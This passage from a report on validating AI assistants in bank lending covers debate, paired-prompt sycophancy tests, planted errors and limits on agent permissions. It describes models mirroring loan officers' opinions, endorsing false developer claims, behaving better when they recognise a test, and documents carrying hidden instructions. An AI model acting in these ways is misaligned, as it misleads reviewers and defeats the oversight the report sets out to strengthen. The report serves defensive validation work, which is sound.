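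Part of this gain came from the debaters having information that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with models as judges, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge did not. When both had the same information, the results were mixed, and the judge sometimes did just as well alone. More capable debaters modestly improved the judge's accuracy.

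The same experiments compared debate with advice from a single model assigned at random to defend either the right or the wrong answer. Judges did better with debate on every task. The consultants described in the previous section, who questioned GPT-4, were closer to the judges with a single adviser, because they heard a long case for one recommendation and nobody argued for another.

Debate therefore seems most promising for a loan file of several hundred pages that a reviewer has no time to read. One model could argue that the borrower meets the bank's policy and the other that it does not, with each quoting passages that the reviewer can look up. This would also limit mirroring, since one debater always has to oppose the reviewer's opinion. Debate gives less protection against shared errors, because if both models misread the same footnote, neither will point out the mistake. Goel and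 colleagues consider debate a more promising form of oversight than grading, but they could not study how similarity affects it, because their measure works only on questions with fixed answers.

### Judging a plan before the results are in

Validators often have to decide whether a model's design is sensible before anyone can compare its forecasts with outcomes. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested a related skill by asking leading models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred.

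Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The test therefore uses only 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

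The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance. Even 60% is marginal, because a model guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% 19 times out of 20.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions included the researchers' scoring guide, which advised against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected most. A bank validator would recognise this second fault, because a model document can address every heading in the bank's template and still describe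 a poor model.

A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. Before their discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. The objection is a fair criticism of the 77% figure as a measure of expert judgement, but it does not explain why models failed to match the choices the experts did agree on.

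*TASTE* resembles only part of validation, most closely the review of a model's conceptual soundness. Choosing the more promising of two research ideas is largely a matter of preference, whereas a validator examines one finished model and can run tests, recalculate figures and ask for missing evidence.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) is closer to a validator's task, because it tests whether a model can judge if the method in a research proposal is sound. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, identified only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered weak and approved all of the sound ones. With a harsher prompt, it identified 55.6% of the weak proposals but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones. At these rates, if a bank gave the model 50 weak and 50 sound proposals, it would catch about 3 weak ones with the ordinary prompt and about 28 with the harsher prompt, but the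 harsher prompt would also lead it to reject about 13 sound ones.

The harsher prompt was better overall, but it also meant that whoever wrote the prompt could choose how strict the judge was. A lending department that wanted its models approved could use a milder prompt. Validators should therefore write the judge's instructions themselves and finalize them before seeing any verdicts.

### What an AI agent adds to validation

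An AI agent could do more than grade answers. It could read a developer's documents, run tests and draft findings about the conventional models that SR 26-2 still covers. Ahmadi Achachlouei argues that banks are likely to overestimate the benefit of such an agent, because introducing one usually means tidying up records and automating tests at the same time. The paper, published in November 2026, separates these effects by defining three ways of working:

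- P0 is how validators work today.
- P1 adds digital records, compulsory tests that ordinary software runs, and a fixed sequence of steps, without any language model.
- P2 gives an AI agent one task within P1.

Comparing P1 with P0 measures the gain from ordinary automation, and comparing P2 with P1 measures what the agent adds. The bank credits the agent with a detection only if it finds a fault that P1 has not already reported. If the agent explains a known fault well, the bank counts that as time saved.

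Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an artificial credit model with five faults among them. In one, a wrong weight raised a borrower's score from 536 to 561 and turned a refusal into an approval. P1 reported this fault and two others. It missed the other two. One was the segment described in the first section, which had 45 defaults against an expected 20. The other was a study that lacked evidence of how one variable affected different groups of borrowers.

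The paper then scores five scripts, each of which imitates a way that an agent might behave:

| Scripted behaviour | Versions judged correctly | All faults found | Faults found beyond P1 | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal validator | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats P1's findings | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalates everything | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
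| Reports harmless differences as faults | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms |
| Accepts the developer's statements | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorsed 3 false statements |

The four flawed scripts look identical on the usual measures. Each appears to have found three faults, but P1 found all of them. The script that accepts the developer's statements is the most worrying for a bank because it behaves much like a sycophantic model, and counting the faults found would not distinguish it from a script that merely repeats the test results.

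When an agent finds something that ordinary software could check, the bank adds that check to P1 before the next round. Ahmadi Achachlouei did this with the test for unusual segments. The script that only repeats P1's findings was then right about five of the six versions instead of four, although nobody had changed the script and it still added nothing beyond P1.

The method also requires the agent to save enough staff time to cover its cost. Suppose the agent costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per validation, and staff time costs $150 an hour. Over 50 validations, the agent must save more than (100,000 / 50 + 100) / 150 = 14 hours per validation, after subtracting the time people spend checking its work. Over ten validations, it must save more than 67 hours per validation.

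No real agent has yet taken the test. The results show that the scoring method can separate behaviours that its author designed, which is much easier than judging an agent's unpredictable prose. Earlier versions of the test passed all their own checks despite nine defects, one of which left missing answers out of the error rate. The author found these defects in reviews that used AI, so AI was probably some help. But the author did not compare these reviews with one done without AI, which is the kind of comparison the author asks banks to make.

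Ahmadi Achachlouei would never let an agent waive a test or approve a model, whatever it turns out to contribute. The agent may propose findings and further tests, but it may not decide how serious a fault is or close a case. If the system fails to save the agent's work, the case stays pending and does not count as approved. The agent must also treat the developer's documents as evidence and never as instructions, because hidden text in a document could otherwise cause it to ignore a fault.

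The paper proposes enforcing these limits through software permissions, but that software is so far only a proposal. A trial in which the agent behaves well would be weak evidence that it always will. With no failures in 12 independent cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, and the bank would need 299 independent cases without a failure to lower that bound to 1%. The agent might also behave better in the trial than it would later if it recognised the trial as a test. If the agent has no access to the approval system, the bank does not have to predict whether the agent would misuse it.

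## Which validation methods still work when the model adapts?

Several methods still give usable evidence, but none covers every form of adaptation. Hiding the reviewer's opinion from the model stops the model from copying it, and deliberately varying the opinion shown measures how much the model would copy. Planting errors in finished memos tests whether reviewers catch them. Loan repayments are the hardest evidence to influence, but they arrive late. When these methods are inconclusive, a bank can still limit what the system may do.

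Suppose a bank uses a vendor's language model to build an assistant for business loans. The assistant reads the borrower's file, drafts a credit memo and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer reads the memo, can discuss it with the assistant in a chat window, and makes the decision.

### Blind review

In a blind review, the model never learns the reviewer's view, and the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the model's output. To test the assistant this way, a validator could take 200 past loan files and start a new conversation for each, giving the assistant only the documents and a standard instruction. A reviewer would read each file and write down "approve" or "refuse" with the main reasons before opening the assistant's memo.

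The assistant cannot agree with an opinion it has not seen, and the early judgement gives the reviewer some protection against a persuasive memo. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who saw an AI's estimate moved their own towards it, giving it nearly as much weight as their independent estimate, whether or not the AI was accurate. A validator who opens the memo first may never know what they would have concluded from the file alone.

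People can still abandon a judgement they have recorded. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants with the least confidence in their answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the most confidence. The experiment had only 27 participants, and the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. A written first judgement helps a bank by leaving a record of who switched, so the validator can ask why.

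Having two reviewers who cannot see each other's verdicts also helps. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes this for a trial of AI agents, and would count the trial as a failure if the reviewers' agreement beyond chance (kappa) fell below 0.60. Kappa uses the same formula as error consistency. If two reviewers each approve 70% of files, they would agree on 58% by chance, and actual agreement on 85% would give a kappa of 0.64. If kappa were much lower, a reviewer's disagreement with the assistant would be weak evidence about the assistant.

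Even in a blind review, opinions can reach the model through the software around it. Zhao and colleagues put a user's preferences in a memory tool rather than in the question. On a test that required searching company filings, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 65% to 54%, and it never acknowledged the influence.

The assistant's standing instructions can have a similar effect. In an example from *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), a model studied one company's filing as an investor who buys shares and as a short seller, who profits when the price falls. A passage about the company's $15.4 billion of liquidity ranked second in the investor's search results but ninth in the short seller's, where the model missed it because it read only the top eight. Even when both roles received the same eight passages, the model recommended buying in one and selling in the other. A validator should therefore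 inspect the whole prompt, including the retrieved passages, not just the question.

Even without leaks, a blind review cannot show what the assistant does when loan officers state their views, and it does not stop the assistant from recognising a test.

### Paired-prompt tests

A paired-prompt test measures the influence of the loan officer's opinion, which a blind review removes. The validator runs each of 400 past applications through the model twice, changing only the sentence that says whether the officer favours or opposes approval. If the recommendation changes for 60 applications, the rate is 15%. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or 1.8 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 11.5% and 18.5%.

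Some of those recommendations would have changed anyway, because a language model's answers vary between runs. The validator measures this variation by running an identical prompt twice on the same 400 applications. If 4% of recommendations change, the officer's opinion accounts for roughly the other 11 percentage points. Both rates are uncertain, so the difference ranges from about 7 to 15 points.

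The validator can check this subtraction by looking at the direction of the changes. Random variation should produce about 16 changes, 8 each way. If the opinion caused the other 44, then 52 of the 60 changes should follow the officer's view and 8 should go against it. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, treats each change as the toss of a fair coin. A count of 52 is almost six standard deviations above the expected 30. If the split were 33 to 27, the rate would still be 15%, but the validator would have no good evidence of mirroring.

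In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used the same design to look for racial bias in mortgage decisions. They took real US applications and placed each one in two neighbourhoods, one with a large minority population and one mostly White, without changing anything about the applicant. They gave 8,373 such pairs to four small open models. In New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 55% of applications placed in mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34% of the same applications placed in mostly White ones.

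Another model, Mistral 7B, made almost the same decisions for both neighbourhoods. But when it refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues did not vary a reviewer's opinion, but an officer's opinion could affect a credit memo in the same way. The assistant might recommend approval in both memos but list four risks for a sceptical officer and one for an enthusiastic officer. The validator should therefore compare the memos' risks and figures as well as their recommendations. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them, so a bank should not assume that telling the assistant to ignore the officer's opinion will work.

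The two prompts must differ in only one respect, which is hard to ensure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* audits SycEval, a benchmark in which models gave in more often when a user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. In the benchmark's two mildest versions, only the early objection named an alternative answer. When both objections named one, the result reversed in three of five comparisons. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. "The officer favours approval" and "the officer has doubts" would likewise be a poor pair, because only the first names a recommendation.

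Even an instruction about answer format can distort the result. In the same study, moving such an instruction from the objection to the original question made one model give in 19 points more often and another 8 points less often. The study also took 20 answers per case. If a validator looked only at a model's most likely answer, a model that gives in on a fifth of its answers would appear never to give in.

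Yes-or-no questions can also mislead a validator. Huang and Zhang found that pressure from a user often pushed models towards "no", however the question was phrased. A validator who only asked "Should the bank approve this loan?" could mistake that tendency for agreement with a sceptical officer. Asking whether the bank should refuse the loan in half the tests, or requiring a full sentence as the verdict, reduces the risk.

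The choice of cases also affects the rate, since opinions change models' recommendations most often in borderline cases. In the same experiments, the rate was about 40 points higher for borderline cases than for clear ones. Suppose the 400 applications include 360 clear cases, where the officer's opinion changes 7% of recommendations, and 40 borderline ones, where it changes 47%. The overall rate is 11%. If 30% of the bank's real applications are borderline, the rate in use will be 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 47% = 19%. A validator should report the two rates separately so that the bank can apply them to its own mix of cases.

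A changed recommendation isn't always worse, so the validator can include applications where the bank's policy gives a definite answer and count how often the opinion moved the assistant away from it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a strict version of this idea, counting only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the researchers swap the order of the options. It also reports more sycophancy over several rounds of conversation than after a single remark, so some of the pairs should run for several messages.

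The test can fail if the assistant recognises it, and a sentence about the officer's opinion might look like a standard sycophancy test. Wording taken from officers' real chats is harder for the assistant to recognise and harder for a vendor to train on in advance. Reading the model's reasoning is not a good substitute for comparing its answers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that written reasoning can reduce sycophancy but also mask it.

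The test is cheap because nobody has to judge whether a memo is good. Generating 20 memos for each of two versions of 400 applications would produce 16,000 memos and cost $480 at three cents a memo. Ordinary software could then compare the recommendations.

### Planted errors

The paired-prompt test evaluates the assistant, but the bank also relies on the people who review the assistant's memos. To find out how many errors they miss, someone outside the review team can introduce errors into finished memos, for example by changing a revenue figure or deleting a sentence about a lawsuit. The reviewers then check the memos without knowing which details have changed.

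Suppose the reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, along with 45 natural errors that the assistant made. If they found the same share of natural errors as planted ones, 60%, the memos contained 45 / 0.6 = 75 natural errors, and the reviewers missed 30. With only 50 planted errors, the reviewers' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so the total number of natural errors could be between 61 and 97.

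This method is most useful against persuasion. Someone plants the error after the assistant has written the memo, so the assistant cannot prepare for the test. To measure the effect of the chat window, the bank could let a random half of the reviewers question the assistant about the memo. If those reviewers find 45% of the planted errors and the others find 60%, the assistant is probably talking people out of correct objections. The bank would need about 170 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

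The estimate of 75 depends on planted and natural errors being equally hard to find, which is doubtful. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI system that looks for errors in published research. The system found 60% of 90 planted errors, but 67% of those in formulas and 54% of those in cross-references. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system found more blatant errors than subtle ones, so whoever plants the errors can raise or lower the detection rate by choosing how obvious to make them.

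Omissions are especially hard to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were all deletions. People have the same difficulty. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that a clinician can find an omission only by noticing what is absent. In a credit memo, a missing sentence about a lawsuit could matter more than any wrong figure.

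The validator can partly correct for this by making a separate estimate for each kind of error:

| Kind of error | Planted | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | Estimated natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 30 | 24 (80%) | 24 | 30 |
| Omission | 20 | 6 (30%) | 21 | 70 |
| Total | 50 | 30 (60%) | 45 | 100 |

The reviewers found the same 30 planted and 45 natural errors as before, but the estimate has risen from 75 to 100. Most of the errors they missed are omissions.

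Someone must also confirm that the natural errors are real. In *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 mistakes the system reported. If the bank's reviewers had reported 54 natural errors but only 45 were real, a validator who used the unchecked figure would estimate 90 errors instead of 75. The definition of an error matters even more. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, found that the share of notes with a reported error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A bank should settle its definition before the reviewers start.

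The validator can also plant harmless differences, as Ahmadi Achachlouei did, and count the false alarms, to stop reviewers from scoring well by objecting to everything. Planted faults can also come with clues that reveal them. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's artificial test case, a note about a "superseded parameter table" hinted at the answer, and automated checks for such hints missed it.

Reviewers who know a batch contains planted errors will probably read it more carefully than usual, so people can adapt to a test too. The bank can reduce this effect by planting a few errors at random in ordinary work. It must keep a list of them and correct every one before anybody acts on the memo.

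### Loan outcomes and live use

Outcomes analysis is the method least exposed to adaptation, because whether a borrower repays does not depend on what the reviewer said to the assistant or on whether the assistant recognised a test. The bank could randomly choose which applications the assistant helps with, then compare defaults between the two groups a year later. This would measure how the officer and the assistant perform together, including the effect of any mirroring between them, which is what the bank needs to know.

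This method needs many loans to be informative. Suppose 4% of 2,000 loans made with the assistant default, compared with 3% of 2,000 made without it. The difference is one percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.1, so chance could still explain it. The vendor may also replace the model several times before the bank has its answer. Missed payments in the first few months and later corrections to memos give earlier but less reliable warnings.

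Refused loans are a harder problem, because the bank never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. An assistant that copied officers' unjustified pessimism would turn away sound borrowers, and these mistakes would never appear as defaults. The bank could approve a small random sample of borderline applicants it would otherwise refuse, though it would have to exclude anyone who clearly could not afford the loan. If it made 100 such loans and 5 defaulted, the true default rate could still be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

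Loans that officers approved against the assistant's advice would be cheaper to study, but officers do not choose these loans at random, and their choices may not be good. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lender overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

Records of live use are also useful long before any loan goes bad, because the validator can replay them. The validator takes 400 real conversations, deletes the officer's opinion from each and reruns them. This is a paired-prompt test made from ordinary work, so the assistant has fewer clues that it is being tested. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* recommends replaying cases with controlled changes to the model, the prompt or the retrieved documents to find out which part of a system caused a failure.

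The validator can also add a line to the same conversations saying they are part of an evaluation, as in the experiment with the Fable models. If the assistant then refuses more of the officers' improper requests, its good record in earlier tests deserves less weight.

### Re-testing after vendor updates

These results all apply to one version of the assistant. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes the assumption that a validated model stays stable between reviews, which a vendor's update can break.

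*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* proposes treating a new model, prompt template or retrieval system as a controlled change. The bank would repeat its tests on three groups of cases: those the old version handled well, those it got wrong, and those where a mistake would be most serious. A more capable model may do worse on some of these cases, because an update can also change when the model refuses a request or how it uses tools.

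Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest measuring how much the distribution of answers has changed since an earlier date. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share. If approvals rise from 60% to 66% of recommendations and refusals fall from 40% to 34%, the distance is (6 + 6) / 2 = 6 percentage points.

A validator should also compare individual cases. If 30 of 400 applications switch from approval to refusal and another 30 switch the other way, the shares stay the same and the distance is zero, even though the update has changed 15% of the recommendations.

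The bank should repeat the paired-prompt test as well, because a model's accuracy can stay the same while its deference to officers changes. It should replace some test cases each time and keep others secret, so that developers cannot tune the assistant to them.

### What published proposals test

Banks do not have to invent their tests from nothing, but the main published proposals pay little attention to the reviewer's influence.

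Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Wells Fargo adapt SR 11-7's tests to generative AI. To check robustness, they would replace words with synonyms, add misspellings or reorder retrieved documents, then see whether the answer keeps its meaning. To detect invented facts, they suggest comparing several answers to the same prompt, because invented details tend to vary. None of their tests varies the reviewer's opinion or identity in the prompt. If the prompt includes the reviewer's opinion, every answer may repeat the same slanted claim, and the comparison will make that claim look reliable.

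Garcia-Lorite and Merino come closest to a test for adaptation. They run a prompt many times, vary one feature and measure how the answers change. Their list of possible variations includes plausible remarks by users and information about who the user is. But in their borrower example, they varied only the wording of the question and the model's randomness setting.

In another task, the researchers varied users' preferences and asked a small Gemini model to name the best music album. At the lowest randomness setting, the model chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of its answers. After the user said they disliked the album, the model never chose it. A bank could use the same method by varying an officer's opinion of a borrower. The researchers found that a remark had a stronger effect in the same message as the question than in an earlier one. Validators should therefore put the opinion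 where officers normally put it.

*Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* includes a case study of a sanctions screening system that uses a language model to reduce the number of alerts staff must check when a bank compares names with sanctions lists. The paper proposes measuring how much the answers vary between prompts, how stable they are and how well they match human judgement. None of these measures requires varying the reviewer's opinion. Measuring the match with human judgement could even reward mirroring, if the model can see what the person has already concluded.

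Two proposals for more complex systems have the same gap, since neither varies what the user wants to hear. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, separates an investment agent's information, beliefs, forecasts and actions so that a validator can test each one. The tests include removing parts of the system and changing its settings. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* proposes testing for robustness to paraphrased and noisy questions.

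The gap probably exists because these proposals extend methods designed for models with fixed outputs. A bank that already tests ten wordings of a question could easily close it by adding two that state opposite opinions.

### Internal measurements and training

In principle, a validator could look for adaptation in a model's internal activity instead of inferring it from answers. This requires an open model or the vendor's cooperation, and the measurements are hard to interpret. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares detecting sycophancy from internal activity with simpler methods. One uses the probabilities a model gives to the correct answer and to the user's answer. According to the paper, this method cannot distinguish giving in to a user from changing an answer because of good evidence.

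Other internal signals could have the same difficulty. A validator would first have to check them on cases where the right response to the user's remark is known, which requires running paired prompts anyway. A signal that passed could then help monitor live conversations, where there is no second version to compare. The methods for detecting when a model recognizes a test are not yet good enough for this, since they did little better than chance on some sets of prompts.

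Vendors may instead offer a model that they have trained to be less sycophantic. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) shows why a bank should examine such an offer carefully. The researchers trained models using directions in their internal activity, which are patterns associated with a particular behaviour, and tested them on 400 held-out prompts. They kept repetitive answers in the total when calculating the rate of sycophancy, because excluding them could have distorted the score of a model damaged by training.

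They also trained models along random directions, which could reproduce some of the changes in how often the models refused harmful requests. Without that comparison, they might have credited the chosen directions with changes that almost any training of this kind would produce.

Training can also fail to carry over to new situations. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on financial questions with misleading user preferences added, but the model did not stay accurate when they tested it with such preferences. Labelling each piece of information with a reliability score helped some models moderately. When a vendor claims lower sycophancy, the bank therefore still has reason to repeat the paired-prompt test with its own wording.

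### Limits on use

Validation may still leave a wide range of possible error rates. Suppose the bank cannot rule out that 2% of the assistant's approval recommendations are bad, and that each bad loan would cost €10,000. On 5,000 recommendations a year, that could mean 100 bad loans and a loss of €1 million. If the bank restricts the assistant to 1,000 small renewals a year, where a bad loan costs €2,000, the same error rate would mean 20 bad loans and a loss of €40,000. The restriction reduces the possible loss to an amount the bank can afford, even though the bank knows no more about the assistant than before.

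Narrowing the task can also make the test results more relevant. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest locking a model to one approved use, providing ready-made prompts and keeping records of what users ask. If officers submit files through a form with no space for comments, the assistant works under nearly the same conditions as in the blind review. Officers couldn't use the form to share useful knowledge about a borrower, so the bank might let them add it after the assistant makes its recommendation.

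Human approval is the most common limit. The OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, distinguishes approval before an action from monitoring by someone who can step in. Credit memos are not urgent, so a bank can require approval for each one.

The framework also mentions reversibility, which depends on the action as well as the system. The bank can withdraw an internal recommendation, but it may not recover money it has lent, and a business that is wrongly refused a loan may lose a contract before anyone corrects the mistake. The bank could therefore let the assistant send an application for closer review, but not refuse it or release funds.

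A serious objection to human approval is that reviewers are fallible. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that people may "rubber stamp" a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skill to judge it, or may defer to the computer to reduce their own responsibility. If the assistant has adopted the officer's opinion, even a careful officer will see little to object to.

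In the lending policy example, mirroring in half of cases reduced the share of errors the reviewer correctly disputed from 70% to 28%. If the same rates applied to the 100 bad recommendations, officers would stop 70 without mirroring and 28 with it. Mirroring would raise the loss from €300,000 to €720,000, even though an officer signed every loan in both cases.

The objection is a reason to measure how well human approval works, not to abandon it. The bank can require officers to record a decision before they open the memo, and plant errors to see how many they catch. It can also set limits that do not depend on the officer's judgement, such as having software block the assistant from handling loans above a certain size. If officers catch only a third of the planted errors, the bank should lower the maximum loan size, because their approval provides little protection.
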